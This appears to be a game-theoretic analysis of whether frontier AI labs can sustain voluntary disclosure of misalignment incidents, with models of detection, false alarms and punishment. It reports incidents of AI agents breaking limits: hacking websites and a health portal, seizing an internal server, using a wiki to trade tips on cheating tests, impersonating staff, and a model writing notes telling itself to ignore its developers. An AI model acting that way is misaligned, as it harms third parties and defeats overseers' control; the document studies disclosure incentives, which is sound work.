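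OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages to one another meant.

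This complicates the definition of full disclosure, which depends on what a lab knows. OpenAI kept quiet about the May escapes for weeks if a lab knows something as soon as one team has seen it, but it disclosed the Hugging Face breach almost at once if a lab knows only when its leaders understand. In the model, each lab is a single player with a single memory, whereas in a real company one team can know about an incident before the leaders understand it.

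The accusation of concealment is stronger in the "wiki incident". OpenAI agents took over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in their tests. The Nightingale collective, an outside group, counted more than 15,000 of their edits. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from OpenAI-linked addresses, which the group took as a sign that staff had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company did not immediately answer when asked what it had known or why it had waited.

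OpenAI said publicly that it had regarded the episode as another instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things. The Next Web sees a real difference between this episode and the Hugging Face breach, because the wiki episode looked to OpenAI like a research finding. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived in June or July, OpenAI had disclosed the incident to a regulator while concealing it from rivals and the public.

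The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from them. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time (ABC News gave the date as 18 July). OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there first saw the message the next day.

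Transluce found its cases in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had used the service to reach pages they could not open directly. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced such activity back to 6 March and, with less confidence, to November 2025. Besides the attacks on the two American sites, they found a failed attack on an Australian health agency. They linked two of the three attacks to the agents behind the wiki takeover, based on shared targets, tactics and timing.

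More cases turned up as more people looked. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attacks on an American education database and on Canada's national archive. The Wikimedia Foundation said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that it had searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents there too.

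Labs also find more when they search harder. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, found three intrusions and published them on 30 July. It noticed only in August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion. Anthropic's far larger search then found the same four intrusions and no other incidents of similar severity, which is some reassurance about that kind of incident. But the false police tip came to light only in late September.

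Some of the shortest delays occurred when someone other than a frontier lab could publish. In UK AISI's own tests, agents exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs, mostly runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and UK AISI reported the episode within about two weeks. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked Epoch AI's website in search of answers that did not exist and impersonated its staff. After Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they got back to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data.

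Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. He offers no direct evidence about their motives, and he concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open. But the incentive he describes is real, because when two organisations hold the same evidence, neither can count on keeping it secret.

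### OpenAI's reporting deadlines

After the criticism over the wiki, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosure. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with the six cases in the table. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. An employee who wants an incident published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

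Fortune counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). So the framework has produced reports, though mainly of old events. The deadlines are also weakest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. Complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track with no comparable limit, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would presumably have gone there. A deadline also can't shorten the time it takes anyone inside the company to notice an incident.

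### Why these cases do not give the detection rate

A long delay may mean that the lab was hiding an incident or that it did not know about it. In the Medicare case, the 97 days consist of up to 54 before OpenAI had documented the break-in, at least 29 more before it sent its email, and another 14 before the government told the public. OpenAI could have been concealing the incident only during the middle period, and it may have spent some of that time checking the facts. With the police tip, most of the delay passed before Anthropic had detected anything. For Transluce's discoveries, nobody outside OpenAI can divide the delay this way. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, notes that OpenAI may not have been fully open about what it knew, or may not have known how far the activity went.

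A second difficulty is that nobody can count the incidents that stayed hidden. To calculate α, one would divide the number of concealed incidents that observers caught by the total number that labs concealed. Five caught incidents would give an α of 0.5 if labs concealed ten and 0.05 if they concealed a hundred. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September. That number cannot serve as the denominator, because many of the episodes may be trivial and the labs had not finished deciding which to disclose.

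Researchers could in principle estimate the total number of concealed incidents with the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one group finds 10 concealed incidents, another independently finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second group found 4 of the first group's 10, so its detection rate is about 0.4 and the estimated total is 8/0.4 = 20.

The method assumes that finding an incident in one search does not make it more likely to turn up in the other. The 2026 searches were not independent, because Cable and colleagues looked at sites that earlier reports on the wiki had already connected with the agents. When searchers follow one another's leads, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the method underestimates the total and overestimates α.

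Timing also matters because α in the repeated game is the chance of detection within one period. If a period is a quarter, observers detected the Hugging Face breach in the period when it happened, but detected the wiki takeover one period late. A late discovery can still lead to punishment, but a lab that discounts the future gives that punishment less weight. The detection rate has probably also risen since July, when outsiders began searching old logs for signs of escaped agents.

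There may be no single rate at which hidden incidents come out. The incidents that outsiders discovered had all left traces on someone else's computers, but several of the cases that OpenAI published in September had not. In one of them, an unreleased model kept summaries of its own work and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, which no victim or web archive could have revealed. Outsiders have almost no chance of detecting an incident confined to a lab's own systems unless an employee talks, as some of OpenAI's did about the wiki.

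## How patient must labs be if concealment is always seen?

In 2026 outsiders discovered some hidden incidents months late and probably missed others. Suppose instead that at the end of every quarter each lab learns exactly which labs concealed something. The detection rate α is then 1 and the false-alarm rate ε is 0, which Naghizadeh and Liu treat as the special case of perfect monitoring. If labs are too impatient to sustain full disclosure under perfect monitoring, they can't sustain it with worse information either.

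Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, each lab discloses everything until some lab conceals, and from the next quarter on no lab discloses again. If all four labs in the running example follow this rule, each gets 3 − 2 = 1 every quarter. A lab that conceals gets 3 in that quarter, because its rivals' reports still arrive, and 0 in every later quarter.

A payoff of 1 in every quarter is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) today. Disclosing is therefore at least as good as concealing if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 2/3. For N labs with constant gains and costs, the condition is

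((N − 1)G − L)/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)G, or δ ≥ L/((N − 1)G).

The minimum patience required is the cost of disclosing divided by the gain from everyone else's reports. A harsher threat could not lower this threshold, because a lab can always get at least 0 by concealing.

Labs would easily meet the two-thirds threshold if they discounted the future only because of interest rates. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study of how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) note that a firm facing an interest rate R has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R). A factor of 2/3 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of 50% per period.

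The threshold falls as the number of labs grows, because each extra lab that discloses brings the others another report. With six labs, each needs a δ of only 0.4. In price-fixing, more participants have the opposite effect. Ivaldi and colleagues put the threshold for a cartel of n identical firms at 1 − 1/n, which rises with n because each firm's share of the profit shrinks. Adding labs lowers the threshold less when the lessons in their reports overlap. If there are four labs and the three reports each receives are worth 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the threshold is 2/2.25, or about 0.89.

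### How long is a period?

The patience required depends on how long a lab can conceal before its rivals respond. If they respond after T quarters, the lab earns 3 in each of those quarters, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 2/3. With a delay of a year, the quarterly δ must be at least 0.90. Some of the cases OpenAI published in September 2026 were up to eleven months old, so delays of that length are realistic.

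The basic formula also assumes that every lab has something to disclose every quarter. If each lab has an incident in only one quarter out of ten, hiding it still saves the lab 2, but the arrangement it puts at risk is worth an average of 0.1 a quarter instead of 1. The threshold rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. Minor incidents seem common enough for this not to matter much, since OpenAI alone had published 19 cases by mid-October, but serious ones are rarer.

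Disclosing a serious incident also harms a lab more. At δ = 0.9, full disclosure in all future quarters is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to a lab, so it would disclose an incident if doing so meant a loss of 8, but hide it if the loss were 10. The threat of losing future reports is therefore weakest for the incidents that others most need to know about. Cartels have the same weakness. Ivaldi and colleagues show that firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is unusually high, because the immediate gain is large and the later punishment is only average.

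### What the folk theorem leaves open

The four-lab result is one instance of a much more general one. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that if players in an infinitely repeated game see everything and are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold it, which is 0 in the disclosure game.

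With three or more players, the proof also requires that the players' payoffs can vary separately. Otherwise the group can't punish one player while rewarding those who carry out the punishment. The four-lab game meets this requirement because a lab that conceals alone gets 3 while the others get 0.

Patient labs can sustain full disclosure, which gives each lab 1 a quarter. They can also sustain a much less fair arrangement in which three labs always disclose and the fourth discloses only every other quarter. The three then average 0.5 and the fourth averages 2, all above 0. Permanent silence is also an equilibrium, however patient the labs are, because a lab that expects the others to conceal no matter what it does would lose 2 a quarter by disclosing.

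The theorem shows that full disclosure is possible, but not that labs will disclose. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory offers little guidance on whether an industry will settle on a cooperative equilibrium, or on which one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar problem in AI development. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance, where a shared disaster becomes more likely the further they get ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. An explicit agreement among labs could therefore help even if no court would enforce it, because each lab would know what the others expected of it.

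### Would the labs carry out the threat?

A threat deters concealment only if the labs would want to carry it out. The grim trigger seems to meet this condition, because silence is already the equilibrium of the one-period game. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the economist Friedman with this way of making threats credible.

But the labs can talk. After one of them conceals, all four face a future worth 0, and each could have 1 a quarter again if they agreed to start afresh, which game theorists call renegotiation. A lab that expects this will conceal, collect its 3 and wait for forgiveness. A shorter punishment makes renegotiation less tempting but doesn't remove the problem. At δ = 0.9, the offender loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 if the labs stay silent for three quarters. That outweighs the 2 it saved by concealing, but all four labs would still prefer to skip the punishment.

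A better punishment leaves the other labs no worse off. The offender could disclose alone for one quarter while the other three stay silent, after which all four resume disclosing. The offender gets −2 that quarter. Each of the others nets 1 from its report, the same as under full disclosure, so they have no reason to let it off. The offender will accept the punishment if δ is at least 2/3, because refusing only postpones its return to 1 a quarter. In this example, the labs can guard against renegotiation without being any more patient.

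With six labs, the same punishment fails. Each of the five innocent labs would get 1 instead of 3 during that quarter, so they would rather forgive. In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Barrett (1999) used the same kind of game to study agreements among countries. He proved that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation if they must also want, as a group, to carry out their threats. Depending on the problem, the limit can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. Adding labs can make patience less of an obstacle for each lab, but it can also make the group's threat harder to believe.

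Punishing concealment with more concealment also seems perverse, because a lab that withheld news of a dangerous fault to discipline a rival would put its own users and everyone else's at risk. Labs that care about safety may be unwilling to do this, and rivals who know that may not be deterred by the threat.

### If the game is going to end

So far the game has had no last round. Suppose instead that all the labs know it will end after twelve quarters. In the twelfth, every lab conceals because no later round remains in which the others could punish it. In the eleventh, the labs know that everyone will conceal in the twelfth whatever they do now, so they conceal then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. A law that forced every lab to disclose from a fixed date could end voluntary disclosure before that date in the same way, because labs could no longer punish one another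 by withholding disclosures once the law applied.

Doubt about rivals' motives can stop the unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has some chance of being a type that cooperates until someone else fails to. Even a selfish player then has reason to cooperate while the end is far off, because defecting could end the cooperation of such partners. Suppose each of a lab's three rivals has an even chance of being this type, so the chance that all three are is one in eight. By the worst-case reasoning in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, a selfish lab that does not discount future payoffs discloses as long as at least 38 quarters remain. That is more than nine years, so small doubts would not sustain disclosure in a short race.

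Labs could also tie disclosure to another relationship between them. *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) describes two firms that first decide whether to disclose and then enter a business partnership. The partnership has two equilibria, one giving each firm a high profit h and the other a low profit l. If each firm could see what the other had disclosed, they could choose the high-profit equilibrium only when both had been open. This would work even if the firms knew when their relationship would end, provided δ(h − l) is at least L. Labs that buy computing capacity from each other or share evaluation tools may be able to tie disclosure to those dealings in the same way.

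More plausibly, nobody knows when the game will end, since one lab may win the race or a government may change the rules. If the game ends after each period with probability h (which no longer denotes a profit), the effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). With δ = 0.95 and h = 0.3, it is 0.665, just too low to deter concealment. The future is then worth 2.99 in total, while concealing yields 3. A 30% chance of ending each quarter is extreme, because it means the game lasts less than a year on average. But if labs need a year to detect and answer concealment, the same calculation applies to a race expected to last a little over three years, which some people in the industry would not find strange.

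Published models of AI races differ on how discouraging this is. In *To regulate or not (2019)*, the time-scale is crucial because companies that ignore safety precautions are bound to win if a company can achieve supremacy soon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* adds that a head start lowers rivals' odds of winning even when the total prize is fixed. This matters for disclosure if writing a report slows a lab down or reveals its methods. Suppose hiding an incident raises a lab's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by one percentage point. The lab then gains 3 instead of 2 by hiding it, and the patience threshold rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

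Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint, at least between firms that can observe each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater patience widens the range of conditions in which restraint is an equilibrium, and the threat of a future race can hold both firms back. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. Neither firm goes beyond a definite level of technology if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

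The hopeful results in both papers depend on the possibility of a disaster that would end every firm's profits. A lab that slows down reduces that danger for itself and others, whereas a lab that reports an incident mostly helps other labs avoid the same fault. The results are therefore better evidence for the general point about patience and quick detection than for any particular forecast about disclosure.

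### Growth

A growing market has the opposite effect from an approaching end, because it makes future payoffs larger than today's. If gains and costs both grow at a rate g per period, the effective factor becomes δ(1 − h)(1 + g), following the reasoning of Ivaldi and colleagues. Growth of just 1% per period raises this factor from 0.665 to 0.672, back above the threshold.

Labs' revenues have grown far faster than that, but the value of the lessons in their reports may not have. If a lab's market value doubles while it learns no more from a rival's report than before, L rises and G doesn't, so growth makes concealment more attractive. Growth also attracts new companies, which may not disclose. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that new entrants can also reverse the benefit of growth for cartels.

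### When the labs are not alike

Each lab has its own threshold, and full disclosure fails if even one lab falls short. A leader may lose more by disclosing than its rivals do because, as Ding argues, its reports can reveal how far ahead it is. If the leader loses 2.8 instead of 2 by disclosing, it needs a δ of 0.93. If it loses 3.2, which is more than it gains from the other three labs' reports, no δ is high enough.

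The other labs could pay the leader to take part. If each gave it 0.5 a quarter, its threshold would fall to 3.2/4.5, or 0.71, but theirs would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. Cartels face the same trade-off when they give a larger market share to a member with more reason to cheat. Paying for reports has another drawback in Ding's model, where a larger subsidy leads to more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one.

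A lab that has fallen behind, rather than the leader, may be the one that breaks the arrangement. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Among 338 participants, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and so did those whose opponent had just chosen it. The response to the opponent was the more robust finding. Being ahead made people less likely to choose the unsafe option after a round in which both had played safe, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each participant's first choice. These analyses were not planned in advance, and participants were choosing how much risk to take, not whether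 to report an accident. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only leaders are tempted to break the arrangement.

A lab about to sell shares temporarily has an unusually high disclosure cost. If disclosing an incident normally costs 2 but would cost 10 in the quarter before the sale, a lab with δ = 0.9 would hide it, because the future of the arrangement is worth only 9. Rivals can anticipate the sale and may suspect the lab of hiding incidents. Anthropic's reports before its own listing show that an upcoming sale does not always stop a lab from disclosing, though outsiders can't tell whether the company left anything out.

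Disclosure is hardest to sustain when one lab never joins. In the four-lab example, the other three only break even by disclosing, so they lose nothing if cooperation ends, and no δ below 1 is enough to keep them disclosing. With six labs, the other five can sustain disclosure if δ is at least 0.5. This matters in practice because the Frontier Model Forum's six members do not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

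Labs may not know at the start whether a rival will disclose. Suppose that three labs are willing to disclose and there is a probability q that the fourth never will. The three can disclose for one quarter and stop if the fourth does not join them. At δ = 0.9, each of the three does better by trying this than by concealing at once if q is below 78%. At δ = 0.7, q must be below 14%. Patient labs can therefore accept a much higher risk that the fourth never discloses. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar role for trust in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm suspects that the other may never stop. With little trust, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop. Labs could face the same problem if each insists on seeing its rivals' incident reports before publishing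 its own.

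## Can a rating body sustain full disclosure if its ratings are sometimes wrong?

Suppose the four labs in the running example accept an outside rating body, which either clears or flags each lab at the end of each quarter. Its detection rate is α, and its false-alarm rate, ε, is the probability that it flags a lab that has disclosed everything it knows. The examples below mostly use the invented values α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that α is above one half, ε is below one half, and the rater's errors about different firms are independent. They use only two verdicts for simplicity, but their results also hold for any finite number of grades.

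In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, a false alarm usually means that the monitor has found a real flaw the firm itself had missed, so the firm appears to have hidden something it didn't know about. They expect this to be rare, because a firm normally knows more about its own systems than outsiders do. That is less certain for AI labs. In 2026 outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents that the company may not have known about, so ε could be higher for labs than for the firms in the model.

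### Why a shared signal helps

If all four labs disclose everything, the chance that the rater flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19% a quarter. The first false alarm comes after a little over five quarters on average. The labs have to respond to it anyway, because if they ignored flags, a lab could conceal incidents without penalty. As long as every lab discloses, every flag is a mistake, so the labs carry out punishments that they know nobody deserves. Naghizadeh and Liu point out this consequence in a footnote.

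The labs can at least respond to a flag together, because they have all seen it. When all labs base their decisions only on the published ratings, they always agree on where they stand in the game. Theorists can then summarise each lab's future after any rating in a single number, its continuation payoff. A set of such strategies, one for each lab, is a perfect public equilibrium if no lab can gain by departing from its own, whatever the ratings have been so far.

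### What the ratings must reveal

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that patient players with a noisy but informative enough public signal can sustain almost the same average payoffs as in Fudenberg and Maskin's earlier folk theorem, which assumes perfect information. The exceptions are payoffs at the edge of the feasible set, which include the payoff of 1 that each lab gets from full disclosure. The theorem therefore shows that patient labs can get as close to 1 as they like, but not that they can reach it.

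To be informative enough, the ratings must meet two conditions. First, a lab's concealment must change the probabilities of the possible ratings (individual full rank). Second, concealment by one lab must change them differently from concealment by another (pairwise full rank). With two labs, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Neither flagged | Only A flagged | Only B flagged | Both flagged |
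|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both disclose** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| **Only A conceals** | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Only B conceals** | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The row for A's concealment differs from the row for full disclosure, so the ratings give some evidence of whether A concealed an incident. The three rows are also linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of two of them gives the third. It is therefore possible to assign gains and losses to the four outcomes that deter both A and B from concealing, without reducing their combined payoff.

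Now suppose the rater publishes only one verdict on the whole industry, an alarm if it would have flagged either lab. The chance of no alarm is 0.9025 if both labs disclose and 0.19 if only one conceals. After an alarm, the labs would know that somebody had probably concealed something, but the evidence would be the same whichever lab it was. The ratings would fail the pairwise condition, and the labs could only punish everyone.

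Naghizadeh and Liu verify both conditions for any number of firms. They check individual full rank when every firm conceals, which is how the group holds a firm to its minimax payoff. Each choice by a firm gives a row of rating probabilities. The entries are multiples of α and 1 − α if the firm conceals, and of ε and 1 − ε if it discloses, so the two rows are linearly independent whenever α differs from ε. For pairwise full rank, they work through the case in which only one firm discloses and state that the others are similar. They write out four rows, one for each of the two choices by that firm and one for each of the two choices by another firm. Two of these rows are identical because both describe the case in which neither firm has departed from its assigned choice. The three distinct rows are linearly independent.

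The argument depends mainly on the rater giving each lab a separate verdict, so that A's choice affects only A's verdict. It requires only that α and ε differ, so a rater that caught one concealer in ten would be accurate enough if it flagged fewer than one in ten honest labs. But the theorem doesn't specify how patient the labs would have to be.

### How much must a flag cost?

A lab that conceals an incident saves L this quarter but raises its chance of being flagged from ε to α. If each flag reduces the present value of the lab's future payoffs by P, the lab gains nothing by concealing as long as (α − ε)P is at least L, so the smallest penalty that deters concealment is L/(α − ε).

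Naghizadeh and Liu reach the same figure by a longer route that also covers unequal treatment of the firms. They split a firm's average payoff v into the present and the future:

v = (1 − δ)u + δE[γ(b)]

Here u is this quarter's payoff, b is the set of ratings, γ(b) is the average payoff the firm can expect after those ratings, and E is the expected value. The normalised continuation payoff, δ(γ(b) − v)/(1 − δ), converts the change in the firm's future payoff into units of this quarter's payoff.

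In their two-firm example, one firm's loss is always the other's gain, and nothing changes if the rater clears both. When they weight the firms equally, a firm that alone receives a flag loses L/(εακ) and the other gains the same amount, where κ = (1 − ε)/ε − (1 − α)/α. If the rater flags both, neither loses anything. Multiplying out gives

εακ = α(1 − ε) − ε(1 − α) = α − ε,

so the penalty is L/(α − ε), as before. With L = 2, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, it is 2/0.75, or 2.67. If Lab A conceals while Lab B discloses, the table gives a 76% chance that A alone is flagged and a 1% chance that B alone is. A's expected loss is 0.75 × 2.67 = 2, exactly what it saved. Under perfect monitoring the penalty would be 2.

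Their numerical example sets L at 1 and shows how the required penalty falls as α rises or ε falls. The formula gives a penalty of 1.33 for the rater used here, 2.5 if α is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, and 10 if α is 0.55 and ε is 0.45. If disclosing an incident costs a lab $30 million, a flag from the first rater must cost it $40 million.

These figures are much worse for incidents that leave no trace outside the lab. If the rater catches only one such concealment in ten and ε is still 0.05, the penalty with L = 2 rises to 40, or twenty times the cost of disclosure. An honest lab would face that penalty once every five years on average.

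### If any flag can stop all disclosure

The simplest response to a flag is for all labs to stop disclosing for good, as in the game without noise. With false alarms, this is much too harsh. At δ = 0.95, it would cut each lab's average payoff from 1 to 0.22, even though no lab conceals anything before the stop. Labs can do better by stopping after only some flags.

Let s be the probability that a quarter with at least one flag leads to a permanent stop, decided by a lottery that every lab can see. The chance of at least one flag is 0.185 if all four labs disclose. If one conceals, it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.95³, or 0.829. The average payoff V then satisfies

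V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − 0.185s)V.

A lab that conceals gains 2(1 − δ) in the same units, and it raises the chance of a flag by 0.643, which costs it 0.643δsV. The mildest effective punishment makes the two equal, so δsV/(1 − δ) = 2/0.643 = 3.11. Putting this into the equation for V gives

V = 1 − 0.185 × 3.11 = 0.42.

More patience doesn't raise this figure. Patient labs can make stops less likely, but they lose more from each one. Patience (δ) must be at least 0.88, because s cannot exceed 1 and δ × 0.42/(1 − δ) must therefore be at least 3.11.

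Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) call this a tolerant grim trigger and note that a temporary stop works equally well. At δ = 0.95, the labs would have to stop disclosing for nearly ten quarters after a flag, and flags would arrive after about five quarters of disclosure. All four labs would also know that the flag was almost certainly wrong, so they would be even more tempted to forgive it than a real offence.

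Labs could wait for several flags in the same quarter, since false alarms rarely coincide. The best results for each rule are below.

| Flags needed for a general stop | Best average payoff | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.99996 |

The average payoff improves, but the patience required soon becomes unrealistically high. A single lab that conceals has little influence on whether the rater flags three or four labs at once, so only a very large punishment would deter it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove a general version of this: when punishments move everyone's payoff up and down together, cooperation in a large group requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with the number of players. The theorem doesn't directly cover the half a dozen or so frontier labs, because it concerns large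 groups, but the table shows the same pattern with only four.

Collective punishment also depends heavily on α. With ε at 0.05, the one-flag rule fails however patient the labs are if α is below about 0.48, because the labs then lose more from false alarms than they gain from disclosure.

### If only the flagged lab pays

Labs can instead use the penance from the game without noise, a quarter in which only the offender discloses. This leaves the other three no worse off. At δ = 0.9, the flagged lab's loss of 3 has a present value of 2.7, just above the 2.67 needed. That margin is too small to cover quarters in which the rater flags two labs, so the labs would need slightly more patience or a longer penance.

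An honest lab is now penalized only for flags against itself. If each flag lowers its payoff by exactly 2.67, it loses 0.05 × 2.67 = 0.13 a quarter on average and is left with 0.87. This matches the value in the last row of the table but requires far less patience.

To bring their average payoffs closer to 1, the labs must transfer what a flagged lab loses to the other labs. They could do this by excusing each lab from disclosing in one quarter out of twenty, with no two labs excused at once. Each lab's average payoff is then 0.95. When the rater flags Lab A, A gives some of its excused quarters to the other three. At δ = 0.99, a penalty of 2.67 lowers A's average payoff by only 0.027, because the loss is spread over a long future. A is then excused in 4.1% of quarters instead of 5%, and each of the others in 5.3%.

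If the labs are more patient, each adjustment can be smaller, so they need fewer excused quarters to trade. At δ = 0.999, they could start with one excused quarter in a hundred and average 0.99. This is how the average under targeted punishment approaches 1 as δ approaches 1. A long run of false alarms could still use up a lab's excused quarters, and the labs would then have to accept a lower total for a while.

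In this model, a lab can hurt another only by withholding its own incident reports, so even punishing only the flagged lab makes the others disclose less. Under the penance rule, three labs would stay silent to punish the fourth in about one of every six quarters, nearly always because of a false alarm. Those three lose nothing in the model's payoffs, but the payoffs leave out the public, which would go without their reports.

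### Levers outside disclosure

Groups that cooperate on a large scale usually have other ways to punish. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors their sales, and a producer who breaks the rules can be fined, have its syrup impounded and eventually lose its farm. The other producers do not stop cooperating or start a price war.

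Labs could imitate this by each paying a deposit into a fund. When a lab was flagged, the fund would take 2.67 from its deposit and divide it among the other three. On average, an honest lab would receive as much from others' false alarms as it lost to its own, so its average payoff would be 1, and no lab would have to withhold a report. A flagged lab would have to top up its deposit to stay in. If its leaving would end disclosure for everyone, it would pay as long as δ was at least 0.73. This threshold is close to the two-thirds needed under perfect monitoring and well below the 0.88 needed for a general stop.

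Labs could also exclude one lab from the exchange, but only if reports are confidential, since a lab can't stop one rival from reading what it has published. With four labs, the three that remain only break even, so excluding one is as bad for them as a general stop. With six, the excluded lab loses 3 a quarter and each of the other five loses 1. One quarter of exclusion would be just enough at δ = 0.9, and only one lab's reports would be missing.

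An insurer could raise a lab's premium after a flag, or a government could buy only from labs with a clear rating. Labs would then not have to punish one another. But an insurer or buyer may have no reason of its own to react to a flag. If everyone believes that all labs disclose, a flagged lab is no riskier than a cleared one, and a competing insurer could profitably offer it the normal premium.

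A flag is convincing only if concealment was already plausible. If one lab in ten conceals incidents, a flag raises the probability that a given lab is concealing from 10% to 64%. If only one in a hundred does, a flag raises it from 1% to 14%. So when the arrangement works well and few labs conceal, customers have less reason to penalize a flagged lab. Insurers and governments would therefore have to write the penalty into their contracts in advance and apply it even when they doubted the rating.

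Penalizing labs for these flags could be hard to defend. With a 5% chance of a false flag each quarter (ε = 0.05), a lab that disclosed everything would still have a 64% chance of at least one flag within five years. A lab that lost a large government contract because of a false flag would presumably sue.

### When ratings are too noisy for the labs' patience

The folk theorem holds the quality of the ratings fixed and asks what happens as δ approaches 1. Real labs have some particular δ, and Naghizadeh and Liu leave it to future work to find out how the minimum depends on α and ε. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, come close to an answer. In any equilibrium of any repeated game with noisy signals,

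gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a lab that conceals when it should disclose, it equals (α − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)), which is 11.8 for the rater with α = 0.8 but 0.053 if α is 0.1. Payoff variance is how much the lab's payoff varies over the game. It matters because a lab whose payoff never changed could not be rewarded or punished.

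The bound can be applied to the four labs. Suppose that a lab discloses in a share d of all quarters. If it always concealed instead, it would gain 2d a quarter on average, and the detectability of that switch would be d × 0.053 with the weaker rater. A lab's payoff always lies between −2 and 3, so its variance can't exceed 6.25. At δ = 0.9, the inequality then gives

4d² ≤ 9 × 0.053d × 6.25,

so d is at most about 0.74. At δ = 0.8, it is at most about 0.33. No clever design of punishments can beat these ceilings, even if a neutral mediator collected the rater's signals and privately advised each lab what to do. The true maximum is probably lower, because a variance of 6.25 would require the lab to alternate between being the only one that discloses and the only one that conceals.

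Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player's signal is correct with probability π. With a discount factor of 0.9, their bound limits the average payoff to 99% of the cooperative payoff if π is 0.8, and to half of it if π is 0.55.

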